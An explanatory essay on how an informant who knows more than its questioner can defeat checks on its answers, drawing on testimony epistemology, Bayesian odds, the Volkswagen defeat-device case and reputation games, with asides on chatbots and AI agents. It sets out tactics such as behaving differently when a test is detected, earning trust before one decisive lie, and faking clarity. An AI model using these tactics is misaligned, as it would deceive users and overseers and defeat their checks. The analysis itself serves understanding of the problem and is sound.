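# How an informant who knows more than the questioner can exploit the ways its answers are checked

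## The problem of judging an answer you could not have found yourself

People learn most of what they know from others, including teachers, doctors, witnesses and reference books. Philosophers call this learning from testimony. The basic question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, is what reason a hearer has to take a speaker's word when the speaker can lie or make mistakes. The question is harder when the speaker knows far more than the hearer, because the hearer has little to compare the answer with. It is harder still when the speaker can guess how the hearer will test the answer and prepare for the test.

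The informant answers the questioner's questions and may be a person, a group or a machine. A check is anything the questioner does to test an answer or its source, such as asking a second question, taking a measurement or getting another opinion.

A patient with back pain has had a scan that she can't read. Her doctor can read it, and he tells her that she needs an operation. He may be right, but he may have misread the scan, or he may earn more if she has the operation. To check his advice, she can ask him to explain it, look up his training, watch how he behaves when she presses him, see another doctor, or wait and find out whether the pain gets worse. He has already met patients who tried all of these checks.

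### Three advantages

The doctor's most obvious advantage over the patient is access to facts, but it is not his only one. He has seen the scan and hundreds of others, and she has not. Showing her the scan would not be enough to close the gap between them.

Turning the screen toward her wouldn't help much, because he can also draw conclusions from the picture that she can't. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, a paper on why laypeople defer to experts, quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a layperson left alone in an observatory, who would not know how to use the instruments and might wreck them. If the layperson did manage an observation that contradicted the astronomers, he could rightly assume that the mistake was his own.

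Access and reasoning power usually occur together, but an informant can have one without the other. Grundmann's *Experts* requires both of an expert, who must have more evidence about a subject than most people, reason better from it, and be good enough at the subject in absolute terms. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get an answer from a friend, a famous mathematician, whenever he asks. Max has access without reasoning power, so he is not an expert, but he would be an excellent informant as long as the friend kept answering. The Indian mathematician Ramanujan is nearly the reverse case. He saw correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them, so a questioner who accepted only answers with proofs would have rejected a good informant.

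The doctor's remaining advantage is knowledge of the patient. The doctor knows that she has read the hospital's leaflet, that she dreads anaesthetics, and that she will probably get her second opinion from the colleague down the corridor. Checking is so hard because the informant knows the questioner's beliefs and methods. A check can separate an honest informant from a deceiving one only if the two would respond to it differently. A deceiving doctor who knows what the patient will look for can arrange for her to find it. Without that knowledge, even a deceiver who knew everything about backs would have to guess which false statements she could catch.

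*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) analyses a game that comes close to isolating this advantage. A judge must choose between two speakers, an expert who knows a number between −1 and 1 and a quack who knows nothing about it. Every value is equally likely beforehand. Each speaker names a number and wants only to be chosen. The judge has her own rough reading of the true number, which is off by no more than a fixed amount. If that amount is half a unit, she can reject any claim more than half a unit from her reading. The quack can't see the reading, but he can work out that a claim of 0 would pass her test half the time and a claim of 1 only a quarter of the time. He therefore has a motive to name a number near 0, whatever the true number is.

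When both claims survive her test, the judge can counter the quack by leaning towards the more extreme one. Hörner and Onuchic proved that in the judge's best equilibrium this bias cancels the quack's gain from moderation, and the expert tells the truth. In their variants of the game, the bias cancels less of that gain. If some numbers are more likely than others, or if the judge already favours one speaker, the quack can give up the most extreme claims altogether. With other patterns of error in her reading, he still makes them, but less often. Their main application is a person comparing answers from two chatbots, where the same drift would produce invented answers close to what the user already believes.

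This quack is a fairly harmless opponent, since he wants the judge to choose him but doesn't care what she believes about the number. A doctor who wants a particular operation to go ahead is more dangerous because he cares what the judge believes and can read the scan.

### Not knowing and not telling

The quack is incompetent and the self-interested doctor is dishonest, and a questioner needs different checks for the two faults. A doctor's training and experience help show whether he can read scans, but hardly help show whether he is reporting this one truthfully. To judge his honesty, the patient would do better to find out who pays him. Grundmann makes the same distinction. Signs of fraud, bias or a vested interest are grounds for discounting even a real expert, but their absence does little to show that someone is an expert, because plenty of honest people know nothing about the subject.

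A competent but dishonest doctor's false statements are also harder to catch, because he can limit them to things the patient can't check. An incompetent doctor makes mistakes regardless of what she can check, so sooner or later she will notice one. Competence therefore makes a dishonest informant more dangerous, even though questioners naturally find it reassuring.

Hardwig noted that an expert's bias or dishonesty matters less among fellow specialists, who can test his arguments and will find him out. A layperson has to accept or reject the arguments more or less whole, so evidence that the expert is lying, protecting a colleague or refusing to admit a mistake is one of her few good reasons not to defer.

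### From Plato to Goldman

Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) contains an early and severe version of the problem. Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", or knowledge of knowledge. He and Socrates suppose that people who had it could tell who knows what and give each task to the right person. Socrates asks how such a person would tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. He would have to judge whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether what he does is right, which requires knowing medicine. So only a doctor can test a doctor, and a craftsman can recognise only others who practise his own craft. Socrates applies this both to people who pretend to know medicine and to people who wrongly think they do, so a layperson cannot detect either.

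Hardwig takes a similar view of testing but is much more optimistic about trust. He wrote that by asking the right questions he might expose a few quacks, but "only the more obvious ones". To confirm a suspicion that his doctor was incompetent, he would generally need to know what doctors know, and asking other physicians about the doctor only makes the chain of reliance longer. Yet he thought it rational to believe the doctor. If a patient has good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons for his view, then she has a good reason to hold it too. On Hardwig's account, this is an odd kind of reason, because it is evidence about the doctor and not about her condition.

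He thought that scientists depend on others in this way too. One of his examples is a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, reporting an experiment whose data collection alone took about 50 person-years. He wrote that many authors on such an article will not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. On this view, experts are in the questioner's position for most of what they use, and requiring everyone to check everything would end gullibility but also make physics impossible.

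In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig first called this sort of trust "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualifier, as Goldman points out in *Experts* (2001). Goldman objected to the word "blind", arguing that if reliance on experts were really blind, a layperson might still gain knowledge from them but would have no rational justification for trusting them. A layperson who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or that one expert's are better than a rival's.

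Put that way, Goldman's view is closer to Hardwig's than the word "blind" suggests, since Hardwig had said in 1985 that a layperson can have such second-hand reasons. They still disagree about where she could get them. Hardwig mostly sends her to other experts, while Goldman thinks she can gather some herself, and one of his examples shows how little expertise this may take. You sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. Perhaps you are entitled to believe him. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a bare assertion always gives a hearer some reason for belief unless there is a stronger reason against it. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You have learned nothing about the cars, but his descriptions no longer give you any reason to believe them.

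Goldman discussed five sources of evidence of this kind, from experts' arguments to their interests, and he knew that an informant can fake some of them. Quick, smooth answers to objections may suggest either mastery of a subject or good coaching. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the days of the sophists and is now in adversarial courts. Grundmann goes further and doubts that skill in debate should carry substantial weight with a layperson, because a quack may perform as well as an expert or better. Grundmann's view is safer when the informant knows that the audience is judging fluency.

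### Claims that become checkable later

Goldman's best answer to Plato is that a questioner who cannot check a statement now may be able to check it later. He calls a statement esoteric if the questioner cannot judge its truth from her present position and exoteric if she can, so the same statement may be esoteric from one position and exoteric from another. His example is a prediction that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person asked about it in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day could look up and see.

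A questioner who waits can therefore check answers that she could never have produced. If an informant keeps making statements of this sort and they keep coming true, she can infer that he has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is or becoming an expert herself. The informant's track record consists of the past answers whose truth she has since learned. She can judge repairs and treatments in the same way. An untrained person can't say what will fix an air-conditioning system, but she can see that it runs again after the engineer's visit, and that systems left unrepaired stay broken for longer. Luck is a poor explanation of repeated success when there are many possible answers; Goldman mentions the tens of thousands of medicines from which a doctor has to choose. Socrates was right that a patient can't judge whether a doctor's reasoning is sound, but she can often see whether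 his patients recover.

Judging experts by their track records has limits. Grundmann objects that mathematics, history and philosophy yield few predictions that laypeople could use for this, and that many scientific predictions come true in laboratories, in a form laypeople can't interpret. Goldman himself concedes that a juror has no opportunity to look up the records of two experts who contradict each other in front of her.

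When a doctor tells a patient "The numbness will go within six weeks if you rest", the statement is esoteric on the day of the appointment, because she can't yet check it, and exoteric six weeks later, when she can. "You need this operation" may never become exoteric for her. If she has the operation and recovers, she won't learn whether she would have recovered anyway. She could test the claim by refusing the operation, but she may be unwilling to take that risk, and even then a bad outcome would not prove that surgery would have prevented it. The doctor can tell which of his statements she will be able to check later.

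### What the doctor can do

Suppose the doctor wants the operation to go ahead whatever the scan shows, and knows roughly how the patient will check what he tells her. He has four options.

An informant may give a true answer because the truth happens to suit him, or because he wants the questioner to find him reliable now so that she believes him later.

He can openly refuse to give an opinion on the scan. She then has no statement to test, though she may draw conclusions from the refusal.

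A doctor showing a patient her scan can tell her something plausible but false. He might say that her spine has narrowed, which would match the symptoms in her leaflet, and no one without his training could look for the narrowing on the screen.

Or he can alter the evidence she will see. He might put another patient's scan in her file, or speak to the colleague down the corridor before she does, so that her checks come out in his favour.

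### How far a check should move the questioner

To compare checks, the questioner needs some way of saying how much a result ought to change her mind. Bayes' rule gives one, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 4 to 1 that the doctor is honest mean that she thinks honesty four times as probable as deception, which is a probability of 80%. The rule is:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

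The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the informant is honest, divided by its probability if the informant is deceiving. The usual form of Bayes' theorem also requires the overall probability of the result, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) shows that this cancels when the theorem is written as odds, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

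Suppose the patient starts with odds of 4 to 1 that her doctor is honest. She asks him to point to the trouble on the scan, and asks again a week later. Assume that an honest doctor points to the same place 90% of the time, and a doctor who made the finding up does so 30% of the time. If her doctor points to the same place, the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, and her odds rise to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. If he points somewhere else, the ratio is 10/70, or 1/7, and her odds fall to 4 to 7, about 36%. A result that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change her odds, however impressive it looks.

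The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. In a medical example from the same MIT notes, one person in 200 has a disease, and a test is positive for 99% of the sick and 2% of the healthy. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50, but this raises them to only 1 to 4. A questioner with strong grounds for suspicion would likewise need a very good check, or several, before she could reasonably believe the answer.

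The patient's sum compares an honest doctor with a deceiving one, so it doesn't cover a doctor who sincerely misreads the scan and points to the same wrong place both times. She could be certain of his honesty and still have an operation she did not need. The pass rate for liars is also harder to estimate than the one for honest doctors. She could estimate the figure of 90 from the behaviour of ordinary doctors, but the figure of 30 holds only for a liar who doesn't expect the second question. A liar who expected it would have noted where he pointed the first time.

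## What a passed check proves when the informant saw it coming

A dishonest doctor who noted where he pointed the first time can point to the same place a week later at least as reliably as an honest doctor would, so the patient gets the match she hoped for but learns nothing from it about his honesty.

The argument behind this example has three premises:

1. The informant can foresee the check.
2. For each check it foresees, it can produce a false answer that passes, at a cost it will bear.
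3. It wants to deceive.

A dishonest informant who saw the check coming passes with a false answer as easily as an honest one does with a true answer, so the questioner can't use a pass to tell them apart. She should believe the answer as much as she did before she checked, because the pass gives her no reason to reject it either.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the questioner starts at even odds that the informant is honest. The table gives her updated probability after a pass or a fail for three pairs of pass rates.

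| Honest informants pass | Deceivers pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of honesty after a pass | Probability of honesty after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 83% | 6% |
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.91 | 48% | 91% |

Suppose deceivers pass a check only 20% of the time when they are unprepared. Once they have prepared and pass as often as honest informants, a pass is no evidence of honesty. The check and the behavior of honest informants haven't changed, so a questioner who has relied on the check for years can easily keep trusting a pass as much as before, even after deceivers have learned to expect the check.

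Deceivers who pass a check 99% of the time have prepared better than honest people bother to. An honest witness who tells a story twice may forget a detail that a rehearsed liar would remember. If deceivers pass more often than honest informants, a pass counts slightly against the informant and a fail counts strongly in its favour. The questioner can't use this for long, because a deceiver who knew how she reasoned would fail about as often as an honest informant does, and her probability that the informant is honest would return to 50%.

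More checks of the same kind don't help. Ten passes with a ratio of 1 leave her at 50%. If the results were independent, ten passes at the rates of 90% and 99% would bring her down to about 28%, even though ten passes in a row look like a thorough examination.

The questioner usually doesn't know whether the informant foresaw the check. Suppose honest informants and deceivers who foresee the check both pass 95% of the time, while other deceivers pass 20% of the time. If half of all deceivers foresee it, deceivers as a whole pass 57.5% of the time, and a pass raises her confidence that the informant is honest from 50% to about 62%. If nine in ten foresee it, a pass raises her confidence only to 52%. So a check can lose most of its value well before she is sure that informants expect it.

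### Most informants are honest

Most doctors, most of the time, don't want to deceive their patients. This affects the starting odds but not the likelihood ratio. A patient who starts at 4 to 1 and runs a check that any deceiver would have foreseen is still at 4 to 1 afterwards, so a pass should not make her feel safer. A probability of 80% may still be enough for her to go ahead with the operation. Burge and Foley, who hold that a bare assertion gives a hearer some reason for belief, could accept this argument, because the possibility of a prepared liar is no evidence that this doctor is one.

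Checking can also improve the odds that an informant is honest before the questioner checks any answer. If preparing a false answer that passes takes effort, people with little to gain from deceiving her may not bother. She would then meet fewer deceivers, even though her check couldn't pick out the ones who remained. A check that liars can pass without effort doesn't deter them.

### Predicting the questioner

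Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The principle does not show that a cleverer informant can foresee a less clever questioner's checks, because it concerns prediction in the other direction.

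The argument for the principle is that if you could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore can't predict it exactly. Yampolskiy (2019) presented a formal proof of a similar result for AI systems smarter than humans. A reader objected in a comment on the Arbital entry that a person could get every move by working through Deep Blue's program on paper. That is true given unlimited time, so the principle has to be about predictors with limited time.

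The argument doesn't settle whether a stronger player can predict a weaker one. If Deep Blue could predict a beginner's moves, it could play as badly as the beginner, which is no contradiction. But sometimes the stronger player can't predict the weaker one. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an agent that is less competent overall but remains unpredictable because it searches among options its opponent handles badly.

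*Vingean uncertainty*, a page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, describes an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. You write down how probable you think each possible next move by the chess computer Deep Blue is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. On any one turn you are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to beat RandomBlue. This sort of unpredictability takes no intelligence, so a questioner can achieve it by choosing her checks at random. She may also know something the informant doesn't. For example, a doctor can't prepare for questions from a patient's sister who reads scans for a living if the patient has never mentioned her.

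Superior intelligence doesn't guarantee foresight, but the informant can still anticipate a check, because it only needs to prepare for the ones the questioner is likely to use. The LessWrong page notes that even a superhuman player may be predictable in a very simple, closed domain, because everyone may already know the best play. A layperson's choice of checks can be nearly as limited. The patient has about five, and the doctor needn't guess which one she will pick if he can prepare for all of them.

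Institutions often make their checks even easier to foresee by publishing them, so that everyone faces the same test and others can repeat it. The informant then only has to read the rules. It is safe to assume that the informant foresaw a standard or published check, but much less safe for a question the patient thought of on the way to the appointment.

### Goldman's list in a deceiver's hands

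Foreseeing a check is not enough to pass it. The best objection to the premise about cost is that a false answer may be too expensive to support, or that telling the truth may be the only affordable way to pass. Whether that is so varies from check to check. Goldman drew up his list to help a layperson choose between two rival experts, and any deceiver can read it. It has five sources of evidence:

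- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of their expertise by "meta-experts", including the appraisals behind formal credentials
- evidence of their interests and biases
- their track records

A deceiver might recruit colleagues to agree with him, or build a track record by telling the truth until a lie would benefit him more. He would have to prepare differently for checks on his arguments, his credentials and his apparent interests.

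Goldman suggests that a layperson who can't judge the arguments on a technical subject can still infer from an expert's performance that he knows more than his rival. In Goldman's example, one expert answers all of the other's evidence with apparent rebuttals, and the other never manages one. The layperson can see who offered rebuttals but not whether they are any good, so a deceiver who knew about this test would prepare a reply to everything, and poor replies might be enough.

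In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), Levy shares Grundmann's distrust of debating skill and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. "Every time" is probably too strong, because a real expert may raise a point that the deceiver hasn't rehearsed, and even a layperson can notice when the deceiver has no answer. But a patient alone with her doctor has no expert on her side to raise such a point.

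A deceiver may not need to fake credentials. According to Goldman, a degree records the certifiers' view that someone has mastered the methods and accepted the facts they consider fundamental. The self-interested doctor earned his degree in the same way as an honest doctor, so it hardly distinguishes them.

A deceiver who lacks credentials can recruit someone who has them. Levy, for example, names Frederick Seitz, once president of the US National Academy of Sciences, as an ally of the "merchants of doubt", Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's term for people who deliberately spread false doubt about science. According to Levy, the merchants of doubt also set up parallel institutions and awarded parallel prizes.

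An informant's interests are harder to disguise. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole gap, since companies may have sponsored work on more promising drugs, but the gap is large enough that it is worth asking who funded a study.

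A deceiver who expects that question can pass the money through a body with a neutral name, or take his reward in a form that nobody thinks of as payment. Levy, citing Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, describes how the tobacco industry funded a great deal of research to cultivate friendly experts and to draw attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Such findings could be true, so checking them would not have exposed why the industry funded the research.

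Hiding a payment is still riskier than rehearsing an argument, because someone else made the payment and may have kept a record. A questioner therefore learns a good deal if she finds a hidden interest, but much less if she looks and finds none, especially when the informant knew she would look.

### When the liar's answer is clearer

A questioner also checks whether the answer makes sense to her, so quickly that she may not notice doing it. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen calls the feeling of clarity a "thought-terminating heuristic", because people take the feeling that they understand something as a sign that they have investigated it enough. Nguyen's 2022 address, *Hostile Epistemology*, places this within the study of how features of people's surroundings, including other people and institutions, exploit their cognitive weaknesses. The exploitation need not be deliberate.

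Nguyen argues that nobody has time to investigate everything that matters to them, so everyone needs a rough signal for when to stop. Any signal that is quicker than a full investigation will sometimes be wrong, and a manipulator can aim for those cases. To imitate understanding, he would offer a system in which all the pieces fit together and each new fact has a place. This is easier for him than for an honest teacher, whose system must also fit the world.

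Nguyen adapted this point from a childhood argument about fast food. Nguyen begged for it because it tasted better than home cooking. Nguyen's mother replied that of course it did, because the companies could concentrate on taste without having to make it nutritious.

Honest informants may therefore do worse on this check than deceivers, as with 90% against 99%. An honest doctor may have to tell the patient that the scan explains the pain in her leg but not the pain in her back, and that surgeons disagree about cases like hers. A doctor who is making up the finding can explain both pains. The patient may make matters worse by insisting on an explanation she can fully follow. Nguyen argues that experts who must justify everything to non-experts have to either lie or limit themselves to what non-experts can understand. Nguyen would still keep some transparency, because without it people would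 be helpless against corrupt and fake experts.

The evidence that people stop inquiring when they feel clarity is only suggestive. Nguyen points to conspiracy theories and to institutions that adopt a simple measure, such as a university's formula for "student success", without examining its quality closely. People might accept such schemes for other reasons, including convenience or loyalty. Nguyen replies that the argument doesn't depend on identifying the right signal, since people with limited time must use some signal and a manipulator could exploit that one too. *The dark side of clarity* (Nie, 2024) adds that an experience of clarity can sometimes compel belief.

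The questioner could learn to distrust answers that are too neat. Nguyen recommends a similar distrust of ideas that are easy to accept and confirm everything one wants to hear, but expects manipulators to adapt. Nguyen's own rule for spirits was that the better the label looked, the worse the drink would be, because marketing people ran many of the new companies. The rule worked fairly well, though it made Nguyen miss a good local rye whose distiller had an artist in the family. If enough buyers followed it, companies would design plain labels, and Nguyen suspects that some already do.

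The same thing happens to any popular check, because the more people use it, the more reason informants have to prepare for it. Nguyen concludes that questioners and manipulators are in an endless arms race. That is convincing for signals like labels, since a plain label costs no more than a handsome one. It is less convincing when faking a quality takes as much effort or money as having it. For example, the cheapest way for a distiller to pass a blind tasting may be to make a good drink.

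### Does using the list take an expert?

Levy has a more basic objection to Goldman's list, which is that a layperson would need expertise to use it properly even if no deceiver had studied it. She would have to understand the subject to tell a sound rebuttal from a smooth one. She would also have to know how the field operates to judge interests, because she would have to decide whether industry money distorts one scientist's work more than grants and the hope of prestige distort another's.

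He compares her to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges a question outside his field. If a virologist's opinion on the economic cost of lockdowns is unreliable, a layperson who tries to settle a dispute between experts has even less basis for her judgement.

Levy doesn't deny that people use these criteria and can gain knowledge from them, but he thinks the criteria extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust an expert with a degree from one of them, while someone who trusts a rival set of institutions will look for their endorsement instead. Both have checked credentials, perhaps equally carefully, and telling the second person to check again won't help.

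Levy's case is strongest for long-running public disputes, because people would usually have already used any criterion that could easily settle one. But this means he is looking at the cases in which the checks have failed. A quack who can be exposed by a look at his credentials never becomes a side in a lasting controversy. Levy accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony. A check that is useless against the best-prepared deceivers can still have a ratio well above 1 across all the deceivers a patient might meet.

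Levy also sets a demanding test for the criteria, which is whether they can show that one layperson is trusting well and another badly. A questioner can benefit from much weaker evidence, since even a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise her confidence from 50% to 60%.

The objection weakens the patient's estimate of how often deceivers pass more, because that estimate depends on how easy the sign is to fake. A radiologist would know how easily a colleague could pass off a harmless feature of a scan as a narrowing of the spine, but the patient doesn't. She may therefore have real evidence without knowing how strong it is. That is less than Goldman hoped for, but it doesn't justify Levy's advice to give up trying to solve the problem.

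Levy would rather improve the signals of reliability than train the people who read them. He notes that when trade grew too large to rely on personal reputation, governments, trade associations and stock exchanges gave people other reasons to trust strangers, and he wants something similar for knowledge. If this worked, deceivers would find it harder to look reliable, and the premise that they can do so easily would be false more often.

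### Volkswagen's two modes

Volkswagen defeated a published check for years. It sold diesel cars in the United States as "clean diesel" and told the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board that the cars met the limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. The regulators' standard check was a laboratory test in which the car runs on a set of rollers, called a dynamometer, and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, called a drive cycle.

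*Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, a U.S. Department of Justice press release from January 2017, describes how the company passed U.S. emissions tests. Its engineers began designing a new diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter American standards. When those involved realised they couldn't meet the standards and also attract enough customers, they decided to cheat the tests with software.

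Regulators had published the drive cycles used in emissions tests, so Volkswagen needed no superior intelligence to foresee the check, and the software in its cars could recognise it. When the software detected a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limits. The rest of the time, its emission controls were much reduced and it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A clean car and one of these would both pass the laboratory test, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1, which made it almost no evidence that a car was clean.

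Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was putting extra stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. To help the software recognise tests, they activated a feature that monitored the angle of the steering wheel, since a car on rollers doesn't turn corners. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company installed the change in existing cars as an update and falsely told regulators and customers that it was meant to deal with durability and emissions problems.

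The evidence against the cars came from road tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned a study from West Virginia University, and Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported it in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the team fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over set routes in California. They drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested on the dynamometer at the California regulator's laboratory.

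The university news article *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much. The software had treated these road tests as ordinary driving. Unless the software could have been made to recognise the portable test equipment, the company could have passed this check only by leaving the emission controls on during ordinary driving, which it had written the software to avoid.

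The measurements showed that the cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, but not that anyone had lied. A faulty part might have produced the same gap, and Volkswagen encouraged the regulators to think so. The California regulator, working with the EPA, tested cars itself and asked increasingly specific questions. The U.S. Department of Justice says that for more than 18 months Volkswagen employees answered with test results, data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical and technical problems. Each answer gave the regulators something else to check while the real explanation stayed hidden.

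The EPA issued its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 cars, from model years 2009 to 2016. Those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times. The EPA's notice about the larger engines at first covered only model years 2014 to 2016. Volkswagen officials then told the agency that every 3.0-litre diesel model the company had sold in the United States since 2009 had the device.

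Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felony counts on 10 March 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements totaled $4.3 billion, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion.

A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software, which it calls "defeat devices," to its checks on manufacturers. The civil settlement also required Volkswagen to test its cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed them.

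## True answers that serve a deceiver

The laboratory readings that misled the American regulators were accurate, because Volkswagen's cars did meet the limits on the rollers. A doctor can also mislead a patient with true answers. He might answer her small questions truthfully for years so that she believes him when he lies about the operation. Or he might never lie, but tell her only the facts about her back that favour surgery.

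### Trust earned for one lie

During the Second World War, German forces took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending its reports to Moscow by radio. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) says the reports at first included accurate and important information, presumably to keep Moscow's trust until a deception would be more useful. The paper's other example is a waiter named Vincent, who would steer the first customer at a large table towards a cheaper starter. The party then trusted him when he recommended the most expensive wine.

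Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed this behaviour as a game in which an informant and a questioner meet repeatedly. Each time, the questioner has to make a decision that depends on a fact only the informant knows. He tells her something about it, she decides, and then she finds out whether he told the truth. He is either a friend, who wants her to decide well, or an enemy, who wants her to decide badly, and she doesn't know which. A friend tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy, and she ignores him from then on. An enemy can therefore exploit her trust only once, and because some decisions matter much more than others, he has to choose which one to lie about.

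Suppose a questioner must state the probability of a yes-or-no fact. She loses the square of her error multiplied by the stake, and her informant is an enemy who gains whatever she loses. She puts 80% on whatever he tells her until she catches him in a lie, and 50% on everything after that. At a stake of 1, she loses 0.2², or 0.04, when she trusts a true answer, 0.8², or 0.64, when she trusts a lie, and 0.5², or 0.25, once she has stopped trusting him. If she asks a question with a stake of 1 and then one with a stake of 5, he gains 0.64 + (5 × 0.25), or 1.89, by lying at once. If he tells the truth first and lies second, he gains 0.04 + (5 × 0.64), or 3.24. If the question with the larger stake comes first, he gains 3.45 by lying at once, but only 0.84 by telling the truth first and lying second.

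These calculations keep her trust fixed at 80%, but a careful questioner would think ahead. If she knew that every enemy waited for the large question, she would believe all answers to small ones and be wary of the large one. Some enemies would then do better by lying early, while she still believed them. In equilibrium, therefore, some enemies lie early and others wait. A clean record is some evidence of friendship in this game, but only because the enemies who lied early have already been exposed.

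Ettinger and Jehiel ran a version of the game with students in Paris. In the standard sessions, eight in ten senders were people who gained when the receiver erred, and the rest were computers that always told the truth. Each pair played 20 rounds, the receiver learned after every round whether the message had been true, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. In equilibrium, about 14% of the human senders would have told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. In the experiment, 28% did so, and they earned 361 points over those five rounds, compared with 292 for people who lied earlier.

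Because so many people waited to lie, a receiver who had seen four true messages was more likely to be facing a person about to lie than a computer. Yet receivers who had seen no lies acted, on average, as if the fifth message had about a 71% chance of being true. More than half grew steadily more trusting of the sender, including in the important round. About a quarter became cautious in that round, and they earned more.

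The receivers had some excuse, because they had been told only that the human senders lied half the time overall, not what the senders wanted. In other sessions, the receivers knew what the senders wanted. Waiting still worked well the first two times people played, but brought no significant advantage after that. People can learn to expect this tactic, but these students learned by playing repeatedly, and a patient may face only one major operation.

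### What a clean record proves

The doctor can deceive more easily than Sobel's enemy if he can lie about something the patient can never check. He can answer every checkable question truthfully for his whole career and lie only about whether patients need surgery. An honest doctor would also answer the checkable questions truthfully, so each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no number of them changes the patient's odds that he is honest.

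His correct answers do show that he knows his subject. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 40% chance that her informant is an honest expert, a 10% chance that he is an expert waiting to deceive her, and a 50% chance that he is sincere but guessing. He then answers ten yes-or-no questions correctly.

| Kind of informant | Probability before | Chance of ten right answers | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
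| Honest expert | 40% | 1 | 79.9% |
| Expert waiting to deceive | 10% | 1 | 20.0% |
| Sincere guesser | 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |

The questioner is now twice as likely to have an honest expert, but also twice as likely to have a deceiver, because the record has ruled out the harmless guesser. Honest experts are still four times as probable as deceiving ones. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) make the same general point about AI agents in *The Confidence Game*: a single result can raise a user's belief in an agent's ability while lowering her belief in its honesty, or the reverse.

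*Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) models experts who differ in both skill and bias. If they all tell the truth to protect their reputations, the person they advise learns only how skilled they are. If some misreport, she also learns something about who is biased, so she may be better off with some lying now, provided she cares enough about later decisions. The 2019 version adds that this works only if the lies come more often from biased experts than from unbiased ones.

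Keeping a record is useful even when everyone passes. The questioner gets true answers in the meantime, and a deceiver who would rather have lied to her gives up whatever the lies would have gained. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, calls this the discipline effect and distinguishes it from sorting, which is learning what sort of adviser one has. A patient whose doctor tells the truth about everything she can check has disciplined him, but she hasn't learned what sort of adviser he is.

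### Gurus who are sometimes wrong

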